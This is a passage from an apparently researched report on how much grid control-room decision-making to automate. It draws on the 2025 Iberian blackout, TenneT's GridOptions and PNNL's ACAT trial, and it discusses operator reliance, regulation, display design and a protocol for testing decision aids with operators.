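In the meta-analysis, "breakdown" means that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task themselves. An aid that keeps running but gives bad advice is a different problem, and possibly a worse one, because the operator gets no signal to take over.

### Events that outrun people

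Full automation is easiest to justify when nobody could act in time. If a protection relay had to wait for an operator's approval, for example, equipment would be damaged.

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to all of continental Spain and Portugal, shows how quickly an event can become impossible for people to manage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, set up an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) introduced the panel's factual report, which covers the conditions before the blackout, the sequence of events and the restoration.

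Operators had minutes to act before the collapse. Power and voltage on the grid oscillated during two periods, at about 12:03 and 12:19. Operators in Spain and France reduced the flow of power to France and changed the switching, among other steps. This calmed the oscillations but also tended to raise the voltage in Spain.

During the collapse, operators had almost no time. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that the first generators tripped at 12:32 and that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. An operator can send a single command in that time, but can't work out why the voltage is rising across half a country, agree on a response with other control rooms and phone the power plants.

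Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Operators had to hurry because people were without power, but they had time to simulate a step before taking it and could stop if a reading looked wrong.

The grid needed faster voltage control during those 90 seconds, but some of the existing automation made things worse. In its summary of the panel's final report, ENTSO-E (2026) lists gaps in voltage control, differences in how voltage was regulated, and generators disconnecting in Spain among the causes. A generator's protection disconnects it to prevent damage, but if the generator was helping to hold the voltage down, the next one becomes more likely to disconnect too.

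When automation acts in seconds, engineers make the decision months earlier, when they choose the settings. Companies therefore need to focus on testing how the settings of many separate devices work together. Operators can help because they know how the network behaves in conditions such as a mild, sunny April day, but they can't correct the settings once a cascading failure has started.

An aid might have been more useful in the half hour before the collapse, when it could have calculated how each remedy for the oscillations would affect the voltage and warned operators. It is unknown whether this would have prevented the blackout. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the experts called the inability to control overvoltage a "key" factor, and a warning doesn't help much if operators can't bring the voltage down.

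Companies also automate decisions that people could make in time. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss transmission company, describes an AI tool that works out how much control energy the grid needs and activates it "fully automatically". Control energy is the increase or reduction in generation that keeps supply and demand in balance. The tool picks the cheapest offers, and operators check it regularly.

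This is a sensible choice for reasons other than speed. The decisions are frequent and small, and the tool can correct a mistake with its next activation. The operator's role is the weak part of the design. Operators have to regularly check a system that is nearly always right, which Bainbridge thought people do badly, and they may find it harder to tell when the tool has gone wrong if they no longer balance the grid themselves. Swissgrid could reduce both problems by setting hard limits on the tool, such as a maximum amount it can activate without an operator's agreement.

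### Recommending an action

Many companies prefer software that recommends an action and leaves the decision to the operator. This makes most sense when good options are hard to find but easy to check.

Network switching is a good example. When a line is about to overload, operators can sometimes relieve it by changing which lines connect to which busbar, the metal bar that joins circuits inside a substation. This costs far less than paying power plants to change their output. Suppose a network has 20 substations, each with two interchangeable busbars and eight lines that can go on either. Each substation then has 2⁸/2 = 128 arrangements, and changing two substations at once gives 190 pairs × 127 × 127, or about three million possibilities. Operators can't search through all of these, but they can use their usual software to check whether a proposed change works.

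*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool at the Dutch transmission company TenneT that recommends switching actions to relieve congestion, either the day before or on the day itself. The operator still makes the choice. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, counts GridOptions among the first AI-based aids that transmission companies have deployed in control rooms, and notes that such aids still only provide context and recommendations.

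NESO, which runs Great Britain's transmission system, found that 13 transmission organisations in Europe, Asia and the United States had tools for choosing network switching that were "partially developed and operational". It judged the technology to be at an early stage. The quoted phrase covers both trials and everyday use, so we can't tell from it how many operators now rely on such a tool.

The operator may also have information that the software lacks. For example, a plan that looks perfect in the calculation can depend on a switch that a crew reported as stiff last week. This is perhaps the best argument for leaving the decision with a person, and it applies even when the software is much better at the calculation.

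The argument for recommendations assumes that operators can tell good ones from bad ones, and it takes surprisingly good judgement for their review to improve the result. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the operator catches and corrects, and f the share of right ones that the operator rejects for something worse. The share of decisions that end up right is

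r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

Suppose the operator catches half of the aid's wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the share of correct final decisions is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.905, so the operator's review adds half a percentage point. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the share is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9455, so the review lowers accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

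A company may still have reason to keep the operator once an aid reaches 99% accuracy, because rejecting a good plan often costs only a little money, while accepting a bad one can cause an outage. With these invented figures, review is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless rejection (0.0495/0.005). A wrong action may not do that much harm in day-ahead congestion, but it easily does in anything that could put a crew in danger.

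The power to reject a plan also helps little if the operator has no time to check it. GridOptions works hours ahead, so an operator can run a contingency analysis on its proposal or ask a colleague. The Vermont operator who followed the wrong restoration plan, by contrast, was responding to a simulated outage. A tool used for day-ahead planning could therefore need a different level of automation if the company later used it in real time.

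### Supporting analysis only

A more cautious company could limit the software to analysis. The software would group the alarms, estimate the fault's location and calculate the effect of any plan the operator proposed, but it would never propose one itself.

This keeps operators in practice at choosing what to do, which the meta-analysis found to be the most dangerous task to hand over to automation. It also makes some errors easier to catch. If the software puts the fault on the wrong half of Feeder 1, an operator who has to plan the switching will look at the crew's report and the callers' addresses, and may notice that they don't match that location. An operator who is given a finished plan has less reason to check.

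Diagnosis and choice are hard to separate in this work. If the software shows that the tree is on the near half of the feeder, the remedy is nearly obvious and the operator has little left to decide. A company that wants to protect operators' judgement would have to hold back part of the analysis too, for example by showing the evidence for two or three possible locations, or by asking for the operator's own diagnosis first. Either would slow the response to routine outages, where the software is probably right.

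Limiting software to analysis also loses the main benefit of a tool such as GridOptions, which can search three million switching arrangements. It makes little sense to have an operator think up arrangements for the software to check instead. The case for limiting software to analysis is stronger for problems that operators already solve well, especially those they would have to solve alone if the software failed.

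### Assistants still in development

The newer proposals cover several stages at once, which makes it harder to say what they leave to the operator.

Researchers at RTE, the French transmission company, published a design for an AI assistant in 2020. The assistant would organise control room information around the operator's tasks instead of separate alarms and applications, and would exchange information with the operator, who could question or correct it. It would mostly gather and analyse information, but would also make recommendations. The design consists of a framework and a research plan, and is some way from being a tool in daily use.

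NREL, a US national energy laboratory now called NLR, has proposed eGridGPT, a control-room assistant that pairs a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. The model would read procedures and logs and suggest actions, the twin would test those actions, and the operator would make the final decision. The twin could also check a measurement against readings from neighbouring substations and the laws of physics. This could catch errors such as the one in Greitzer and Podmore's restoration scenario, where a faulty micro-switch made an open breaker appear closed.

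Simulation is a good check on a language model, which can invent things that sound right. If the model proposes closing a switch that doesn't exist, the simulation will reject the plan. But a power-flow simulation doesn't include everything that makes switching safe. It doesn't represent work crews, for example, so it would accept a plan that energises a line while a crew is still working on it. If the language model wrongly stated that the crew had released its clearance, the simulation would not catch the error.

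NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents this work alongside principles for organisations that must avoid accidents, including deference to expertise and a reluctance to simplify. These principles are good, and some uses of a language model conflict with them. For example, a short, fluent summary of two hundred alarms is a simplification, and the operator can't tell from reading it which alarm the model left out.

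The published AI plans of ERCOT and PJM, two large US organisations that run transmission systems and are often mentioned as early users of AI, cover control rooms less than one might expect. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how machine learning "can assist" operators in Texas with real-time insights and recommendations. It lists possible applications, which isn't evidence that operators use them. PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington DC, announced in April 2025 that it would work with Google and its sister company Tapestry on AI for processing requests to connect new power plants. That work helps planners and doesn't change who makes decisions during an outage.

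### What rules and guidance require

The rules below limit what a company can do with the operator, but they don't specify which stage or level of automation to choose.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American transmission network, said in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that the operator has the final input. The white paper is guidance and doesn't bind companies as NERC's standards do. The principle also doesn't specify how carefully the operator must review a recommendation. An operator who accepts every recommendation within three seconds meets it, and so does one who checks each against a contingency analysis. It can't apply literally to protection relays, which act faster than an operator can respond.

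The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

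The act therefore makes operator expertise a legal matter, at least for systems that count as safety components. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a fully automatic system can comply if someone competent can monitor and stop it. It is harder to say which grid tools count as safety components. Software that disconnects equipment to prevent damage probably does. A tool that suggests cheaper ways to relieve tomorrow's congestion may not, although following a bad suggestion could overload a line.

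The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply. A company planning a purchase should check the date in the current text of the act. It would be wise to design for the duties either way, because a control room tool will probably still be in use when they apply.

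New York has started by collecting information on how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission took up an order on AI in gas, water and electric utilities. Walton (2026) describes it as an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Companies must report twice a year on how they use AI and which kinds of model are involved, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by about mid-November. The regulators' concerns include privacy and false information generated by models.

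*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions uses in inspections, outage modelling and customer service, so most of the reports may have little to do with switching. Listing tools by type of model also leaves out what matters most for operators. A simple statistical model that opens breakers by itself deserves more attention than a generative model that drafts the shift log. The commission would learn more if it also asked which of the four stages each tool covers and what happens if the operator does nothing.

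### A procedure for allocating a decision

A company can work through the following steps for each decision it is thinking of automating. The right level of detail is about that of "whether to supply the far half of a feeder from its neighbour", since "fault handling" is too broad to allocate.

1. **Calculate the time available.** Take the time until harm occurs and subtract the time needed to carry out the action. Compare the result with how long qualified operators take in a simulator, using the slower ones and not the average. If they can't decide in time, automate the decision fully, and have engineers and operators agree on its limits in advance.
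2. **Ask whether a mistake can be undone before it does harm.** If it can, more automation is acceptable. If it can't, a person should approve the action whenever time allows.
3. **Measure the aid's reliability on this decision.** A supplier's average over all cases isn't enough, because most cases are easy. Test it on storms, bad data and unusual switching, then estimate from the formula above whether an operator's review would help.
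4. **Test whether operators could make the decision unaided.** If they could, and would need to when the aid fails, leave them enough of the choice to stay in practice. If they couldn't, their approval offers little protection, and the company needs either to train them or to prepare a safe fallback that requires less skill.
5. **Decide what happens if the operator doesn't respond.**

The table applies the procedure to decisions from earlier examples. The allocations are judgements, and a company with different equipment or less experienced operators could reasonably choose differently.

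| Decision | Time to decide | Can a mistake be undone in time? | Could operators do it unaided? | Suggested allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip a short-circuited line | Under a second | Often, by reclosing | No | Automatic, then inform the operator |
| Activate reserves to balance the grid | Seconds to minutes | Usually | Yes, but not continuously for a whole shift | Automatic within limits, with manual practice |
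| Relieve a line that will overload tomorrow | Hours | Yes | They can check a plan but not search them all | Recommend several plans |
| Reroute power after a tree falls on a feeder | Minutes | No, if it connects a healthy feeder to the fault | Yes | Support analysis, and let the operator choose |
| Restore the network after a blackout | Minutes to hours per step | Sometimes | Only with regular practice | Simulate each step the operator proposes |
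| Re-energise a line after a repair | As long as it takes | No | Yes | Operator decides, and software can only refuse |

In the last row, the software can block the operator's command to close a switch while any clearance on that section is still open. It can't authorise the switching, because a mistake there could kill someone, whereas blocking a command by mistake makes customers wait a little longer for their power.

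The right level of automation can also change during an event. For the overloaded line, the operator had five minutes to decide. The software could recommend moving 50 MW and wait for approval during the first four. If the operator still hadn't answered, it could warn that it would act in one minute unless someone stopped it. Operators would need to learn this rule and practise with it beforehand so that they understand the countdown when it appears.

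## Designing a decision aid and testing it with operators

An aid can handle the right part of a decision and still be useless if its advice is hard to read or the screen doesn't show operators when to doubt it. Both problems came up when PNNL tried out an AI recommender for contingency analysis.

### The Pacific Northwest recommender

The AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) is a prototype for use when contingency analysis predicts that losing a line would overload equipment or disturb the voltage. It searches for steps that would bring the network to a known stable state. A neural network then checks whether those steps would cause new violations, and the result appears as text on a large monitor.

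Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested ACAT with a single pilot participant, who was not a working operator. In a companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had real-time control room experience. One participant can't show how operators in general respond to an aid, so the study is more useful for finding faults to fix and rehearsing the measurements.

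After a day's training on a standard test network of 118 nodes, he worked through seven scenarios twice, once with ACAT and once without, on different days. In each, he had to find the predicted violation, try out remedies in a study copy of the network, and apply the one he chose to the simulated live network. In the hard scenario, the contingency analysis software couldn't reach a solution, so he had only a paper manual in one run and the manual plus ACAT in the other.

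The researchers timed him and calculated two penalties. The action penalty measures how much he changed the network, and the system penalty measures how far equipment was still outside its limits at the end. The table shows his first run in each condition, on the live network. Lower values are better on every measure.

| Scenario | Seconds, without / with ACAT | Action penalty, without / with | System penalty, without / with |
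|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 113 / 8 |
| Easy 2 | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| Easy 3 | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| Medium 1 | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| Medium 2 | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
| Medium 3 | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | 46 / 79 |
| Hard | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | 1 / 0 |

Both papers say he was generally slower with ACAT, but this depends on which runs are counted. The times above average 467 seconds with ACAT and 485 without. The time of zero comes from a run in which he remembered the answer, and excluding that scenario gives averages of 544 seconds with ACAT and 467 without. He also repeated three scenarios without ACAT, finishing each in under 200 seconds, and including those runs also makes his average time longer with ACAT. With ACAT, the action penalty fell in three scenarios and rose in four. The data don't show that ACAT helped or did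 harm.

The results on his trust in ACAT are clearer. After each run, he rated ACAT or the manual from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reliability and understandability. ACAT's average rating was between 1.7 and 2.3 in five of the seven scenarios, about a point below the manual's. In his first scenario, he rated ACAT's reliability and competence about as highly as the manual's, but those ratings had dropped by the second.

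He had good reasons for ignoring ACAT's recommendations. ACAT identified places by node number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate every recommendation. It often proposed cutting off customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and it never proposed switching a line or starting an idle power plant. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, describe control room staff as traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. His hesitation looks like sound judgement, but the ACAT researchers don't count how many recommendations were right or how many he followed, so nobody can tell how often he was wrong to ignore one.

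The operator's self-ratings may be unreliable. He reported little difference in workload between the conditions on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, but his heart rate variability suggested a higher load with ACAT in three scenarios and a lower load in one. He also gave his performance the top mark in every scenario, including those where violations remained. In Medium 3 with ACAT, he found a plan in the study copy that removed every violation, then left out one of its steps on the live network because he was confident he didn't need it. Software could catch such slips by comparing the commands an operator sends with the plan they just tested.

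Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues later reported more favourable figures in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (2023). A person with the recommender did as well as or better than "the participant" without it in 57% of scenarios, and better than the tool alone in 83%. The study again measured how much they changed the network, not whether the remedy was right. Since 57% matches four scenarios out of seven and 83% matches five out of six, the percentages may come from very few cases, and perhaps from the same engineer.

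### Showing the cues

Even if ACAT had used substation names, its user could not have checked its reasoning. Suppose an aid places a fault on Feeder 7 near the bridge. It could add "87% confident", or it could list its evidence: two recloser operations in strong gusts, a caller who saw a flash by the river, and a report of overgrown trees. An operator can do little with the percentage but can check the evidence against what they know. For example, they may know that a crew cut those trees back yesterday.

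*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) distinguishes explanation from context, which designers often treat as the same thing. An explanation is produced afterwards and describes how the algorithm reached its answer. Context is the properties of the task and its surroundings that both the person and the algorithm should consider, such as the cues on Feeder 7. Laboratory experiments give some support for this approach. Participants who got help with their own judgement of the situation relied less on a faulty recommender and could describe its limits. Nobody seems to have repeated this with grid operators.

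An event at TenneT shows how much time an operator can lose when a cue is missing. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster describes watching a senior operator notice a line at 110% of its permitted loading, though the forecast had shown no problem. The loading rose to 120%, and the operator tested two switching plans, neither of which worked. He then isolated part of the network, knowingly giving up its protection against a further failure, and arranged for two producers to cut their output. He discovered only afterwards that the cause was a plant producing 70 megawatts after declaring an output of zero.

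A decision aid that showed declared and measured output side by side could have shown him this at the start. Switching recommendations alone might have made things worse, because a tool such as TenneT's GridOptions works from the same forecasts and would have started with incorrect data.

Showing the cues behind a diagnosis takes up screen space and reading time. It can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. For example, on a windy day, three plausible reasons to think a tree branch caused the fault will persuade most people. The display should therefore also list what the aid has not taken into account, such as the crew's last phone call.

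### Asking for the operator's diagnosis first

A designer can also hold back the aid's answer until the operator has given one. On Feeder 1, the operator would click on the near or far half of the line, and the screen would then show the aid's estimate of the location. If the two answers differed, the screen would show the evidence for each; otherwise, work would continue.

This keeps the first answer on the screen from swaying the operator's judgement. It also suits the way operators work. Koster found that they form a theory about what is happening and look for confirmation in other systems, rather than passively watching data. Transmission staff interviewed by Svensson and colleagues already do something similar when they compare their separate analyses.

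Requiring operators to give a diagnosis before they see the aid's answer takes a few seconds while customers are without power, and it irritates operators when the diagnosis is obvious. Under pressure, they may click on anything to get to the aid's answer. A sensible design would require a diagnosis only where a mistake could spread the outage, and would drop the requirement when seconds matter. None of the grid trials described here used this feature, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on practice between colleagues.

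### Evidence for and against a plan

Most aids offer a ranked list of options, which is useful when there are too many for a person to search. But research on recognition-primed decisions found that experienced operators usually start with one plan and test it. An aid should let them enter that plan and show them the reasons for and against it.

Suppose the operator on Feeder 7 wants to move all the customers beyond the fault to Feeder 4. The screen might show:

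| | Move everyone now | Move half now, half after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| For | Restores 600 customers in five minutes | Keeps Feeder 4 at 93% of its rating |
| Against | Feeder 4 reaches 108% at six o'clock | 300 customers wait until eight |
| Unknown | Crew has patrolled only half the line | Crew has patrolled only half the line |

The first column shows the operator's plan and the second shows the aid's best alternative. The last row matters most, because neither plan is safe until the crew finishes.

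Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) write in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* that GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options. They expect this to reduce both overreliance and underreliance, but they didn't test it. Koster adds that operators can't enter their own ideas in the current version.

A tool that evaluates any plan an operator might think of is harder to build than one that ranks plans it generated itself, and its output takes longer to read. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that produces recommendations in under three seconds and projects their effects. But the ACAT trial suggests that the delay may come from the person reading the output rather than from the computer's calculation.

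### Warning about unfamiliar cases

ACAT's developers had trained it on line and transformer outages in one network whose connections never changed. A real network's connections change whenever someone opens a switch, so such a tool would soon encounter cases unlike any in its training. It would still produce answers for those cases, and they would look the same as its reliable ones.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, turned a related problem into a competition. Each entrant's software ran a simulated network and had to alert a human operator in advance when it had little confidence in its next action. Each alert used up part of a fixed budget representing the operator's attention, so software that warned about everything soon ran out. The budget is a good idea, but the competition compared computer programs and represented the operator's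 attention only as a number in a simulation.

A model can also be confident and wrong about a case unlike any in its training data, so checking for low confidence can miss unfamiliar cases. A second, simpler check would compare the case with the training data. If that data covers loads between 400 and 900 megawatts with at most one line out of service, and two lines are out tonight, the screen should show that the case is outside the training data, whatever the model's confidence.

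Warnings have drawbacks even when they work fairly well. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a warning appears in 7 of those 10 but also in 18 of the 90 cases where the aid is right. The operator sees 25 warnings, of which only 7 (28%) are justified, and may learn to dismiss them. The three errors without a warning could become more dangerous than they were before warnings were added, because operators will take the absence of a warning as reassurance. A company therefore has to test the warnings with the operators who receive them.

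### Different support for novices and experts

Novices and experts need different things from the same screen. A novice may not know why two recloser operations matter, so the aid should explain their significance and ask the novice for a diagnosis first. An expert already knows this and mainly needs to be alerted to anything that contradicts the plan.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes an AI assistant for grid studies. Trainees could use it to explore how the grid behaves without first mastering each simulation program, and it would suggest other approaches when experienced operators are too busy to mentor them. This could help, but trainees would partly be learning how the software works, which is easier to teach than judgement about the grid.

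Someone using a decision aid can be a novice in the subject, the tool or both. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) had 85 people analyse home energy use with OpenAI's GPT-4o and grouped them by their knowledge of the subject and of AI. A control room needs the same distinction. The engineer who tried ACAT was an expert on power systems but new to the tool, and he said he hadn't used it enough to judge its reliability. Jung and colleagues relied on self-ratings, though, which can be a poor guide to skill. They also compared the groups on 20 measures, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of those comparisons would come out significant by chance even if the groups didn't differ.

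The evidence that aids help novices more comes from medicine, such as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial. A grid company shouldn't set the level of support by job grade, because a veteran from another region is a novice on an unfamiliar network. Letting operators open or close the explanations themselves is simpler, but those who most need an explanation may close it.

### Two-way exchange at TenneT

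Several of these features require the operator to give the aid information, but at present information flows mostly from the aid to the operator. Koster's thesis describes how the two might exchange information over three time horizons.

In real time, the aid reports that a failure has left the network insecure. The operator looks at the existing plans and asks for a new calculation, limited to one region and five minutes. The aid returns options with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses.

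Later the same day, the operator has time to work with the aid over several rounds. The operator notices that one substation arrangement appears in most of the good plans, fixes it in place and asks the aid to improve the rest. They build a plan in stages, from light adjustments to drastic ones. The aid keeps checking it against new forecasts and alerts the operator if the plan is no longer enough.

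Four forecasts for the next day might agree that there will be congestion but disagree about where. The operator has the aid find remedies for two of the forecasts, then tests each set of remedies against the other forecast. If some remedies work for both, the operator keeps them in reserve and waits.

In these exchanges, the software and the operator each do what they are good at: the software searches, and the operator decides which part of the search is worthwhile. The exchanges also take effort, and the real-time version requires an operator to define a calculation during an emergency. That version may be the least realistic, because the operators Koster watched narrowed their attention to a few indicators when congestion occurred.

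Koster turned the patterns into a mock-up dashboard. Operators can drag a timeline back to see how a forecast has changed, and track whether each saved plan still works. TenneT's lead engineer for the tool compared it to watching rain move across a weather radar. He also questioned whether operators should steer the calculation at all, since a properly constrained optimiser should ideally do the job alone. That objection is serious for problems the software can model completely, but weaker when its data are wrong, as with the undeclared 70 megawatts.

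In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster present the same line of work as a first step. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) sets a wider goal, that an aid should also support learning, appropriate trust and motivation, and finds that GridOptions currently concentrates on the decision itself.

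### A single display

Operators also have to find the aid's advice among everything else on their screens. The operators Koster observed each had six displays and shared a wall of monitors. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes RTE's assistant, an early attempt to unify such screens. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022), by a larger group that included TenneT and Delft, develops the idea, which the group calls hypervision.

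In this design, each task appears as a digital card, and the software orders the cards by urgency. A card might appear hours before an expected overload, with a first diagnosis that the software updates as forecasts change. The operator can accept a recommended action or enter another one, and the card then shows the procedure and lets the operator carry it out. Colleagues see the same card, so an unfinished job doesn't depend on anyone's memory when shifts change.

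The cards follow a model called the decision ladder, whose steps lead up from noticing an event to weighing goals, then down to planning and acting. Novices go through every step, while experts skip from the upward side to the downward side when they recognise the situation. A card that records the current step lets an operator go back one step instead of starting again.

Putting ranked cards on a single display would spare operators much searching, but it has two risks. The first is that the software may rank a card wrongly, and operators may never look at an important card in tenth place. The second is that operators may lose a way to catch errors, since Koster found that they use the search across separate systems to check the systems against each other. If every figure on a card comes from one faulty estimate, the figures will agree and the operator will have no reason to doubt them.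 The display should therefore show where each figure comes from and give operators easy access to at least one independent source.

Marot and colleagues warn that operators who merely verify recommendations may accept them without thinking and lose their skills, and they want an assistant that operators can question over several rounds. They suggest that grid operators will become "navigators", as pilots did when autopilots took over the steering. This comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because the airline pilots studied by Casner and colleagues navigated badly once the flight computer was off.

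### What operators have tried

| Design | Who tried or reviewed it | What the trial covered |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (Viebahn and colleagues) | Eight senior operators | The working tool, with no poor recommendations |
| ACAT (Wenskovitch and colleagues) | One research engineer | A prototype in seven simulated scenarios |
| Two-way dashboard (*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*) | Two TenneT experts, no operators | A mock-up, in two one-hour online sessions |
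| Alerts at low confidence (Marot and colleagues) | Competing computer programs | A simulated network and a simulated attention budget |
| Single display with task cards (Marot and colleagues) | Nobody, as it is a proposal | Nothing yet |

Only the GridOptions trial involved working operators, and it included all eight of the tool's users. Each did 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four of them without difficulty, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was moderate, at 69.

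Three of the operators, two of whom had been among the best in the first round, then did some larger tasks freely. They all rated usability at 92 and workload at 0.0. A workload of zero is hard to believe for congestion management, and probably means that the tasks were too easy to give any indication of workload on a difficult day.

The tasks also measured whether operators could use the tool, not whether they made better decisions with it. The researchers acknowledge that the AI never gave a poor answer in the trial. Operators followed almost exactly the 20 steps that the designers expected, but they sometimes skipped the last two, opening the substation drawing and viewing the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping these steps saves time when the recommendation is right, but operators could miss a wrong switch that the drawing would show.

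Koster argues that testing the dashboard with operators would have meant little at such an early stage and that staff shortages made it impractical. The shortages are a convincing reason, but the early stage is a less convincing one, because in the ACAT trial one informed user quickly found a fault that the developers had missed, the use of node numbers in place of names. Both people who reviewed the dashboard were also close to the project.

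### Measuring reliance

A trial in which the aid is never wrong can't detect overreliance. This invented example shows how much such a trial could miss. Operators handle 100 cases with an aid that is right in 90. They accept the aid's answer in 88 of those and wrongly reject it in 2. In the 10 cases where the aid is wrong, they catch the error and solve the problem in 3 and accept the wrong answer in 7. Without the aid, similar operators solve 85 of the same 100 cases.

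| Correct decisions | Aid right (90 cases) | Aid wrong (10 cases) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 79 | 6 | 85 |
| Aid alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Operators with the aid | 88 | 3 | 91 |

The aid raises the total from 85 to 91, but in the cases where it fails, operators solve only half as many as they would have solved without it. The company keeps operators to handle those cases, so the higher total is not enough to call the aid a success.

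Three rates describe this better than a total:

- Accepting wrong answers: 7/10 = 70%
- Rejecting right answers: 2/90, or about 2%
- Accepting any answer: (88 + 7)/100 = 95%

The last rate, the share of answers operators accept, is the easiest to collect because software logs it automatically. It is also the least informative, because its meaning depends on how accurate the aid is. Accepting 95% of answers shows too much trust here, but would show too little if the aid were perfect.

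Operators alone would have failed in four of the ten cases, so the seven accepted errors are not all overreliance, and the aid accounts for a net loss of three.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how often the aid fails. The aid adds 9 correct decisions in 90 cases when it is right, or 0.1 per case, and costs 3 in 10 when it is wrong, or 0.3 per case. If w is the share of cases in which it is wrong, the gain and the loss are equal when

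0.1(1 − w) = 0.3w, so w = 0.25

If the operators' behaviour stayed the same, the aid would raise the total as long as it was wrong in fewer than a quarter of cases. It may be wrong in 10% of cases over a year but in 40% during an ice storm, when the decisions matter most.

In the same example, asking operators for their own diagnosis first could expose six of the aid's ten failures. If they diagnosed as well as they do alone, they would disagree with the aid in 17 cases, 11 in which only the aid was right and 6 in which only they were right. They would still have to work out which answer to believe, so the company should record the first diagnosis, the aid's answer and the final decision. It can then count how often operators changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one and how often they gave up a right one.

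### A test protocol

PNNL ran experiments on grid tools well before ACAT, including one on how two visualisation tools affected decision quality. Decision quality is the right measure because an operator can like a tool that misleads them. To detect the pattern in the table above, a test needs the following steps.

1. **Choose operators by measured skill.** Give candidates about ten short cases without the aid, and pick around 20 people from across the range of scores. Record their familiarity with the network and with AI tools separately. Don't reuse these cases to calculate the aid's benefit. Some people score low through bad luck and will do better next time whatever happens, which would make the aid seem to help weak operators most.

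2. **Prepare two matched sets of cases.** Each set contains the same kinds of fault with different locations and details. Half the operators work with the aid on the first set and without it on the second, and the other half do the reverse. This stops them from remembering answers, which spoiled at least one of the ACAT runs.

3. **Make the unaided baseline a fair one.** Operators without the aid should have well-organised alarms and procedures on screen. Otherwise, the aid may get credit for tidying up a bad display. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a suitable design for a simulated chemical plant. It divided 92 people into four groups with different levels of support, and only the most advanced level included an AI aid. The participants had an average age of 25 and came mostly from chemical engineering, so a grid company can borrow the design but not the results.

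4. **Train operators on the aid.** They should see it succeed and fail before the test begins, and know that it may fail again.

5. **Plant failures at a realistic rate.** If the aid is wrong in one case out of ten, the test should be too, because operators who meet an error every few minutes will become unusually careful. The first failure should come after a long run of good advice. The errors should be ones the aid really makes, such as using an out-of-date switch position.

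6. **Score each type of case separately,** using the rules for safe switching and correct diagnosis that the company applies in its simulator. Assessors shouldn't know which operators had the aid.

An aided session of 40 cases might look like this:

| Type of case | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Routine fault, aid right | 28 | Whether the aid saves time without adding errors |
| Difficult fault, aid right | 8 | Whether operators accept good advice they wouldn't have thought of |
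| Aid wrong, and a cue on the screen contradicts it | 2 | Whether operators look at the cues |
| Aid wrong, and only the crew knows | 1 | Whether operators still question the crew |
| Aid wrong because the case is unfamiliar | 1 | Whether the warning works |

The unaided session can be shorter, with four cases of the kinds the aid fails on and 16 others. At five minutes a case, each operator needs five hours in total, which fits into two sessions.

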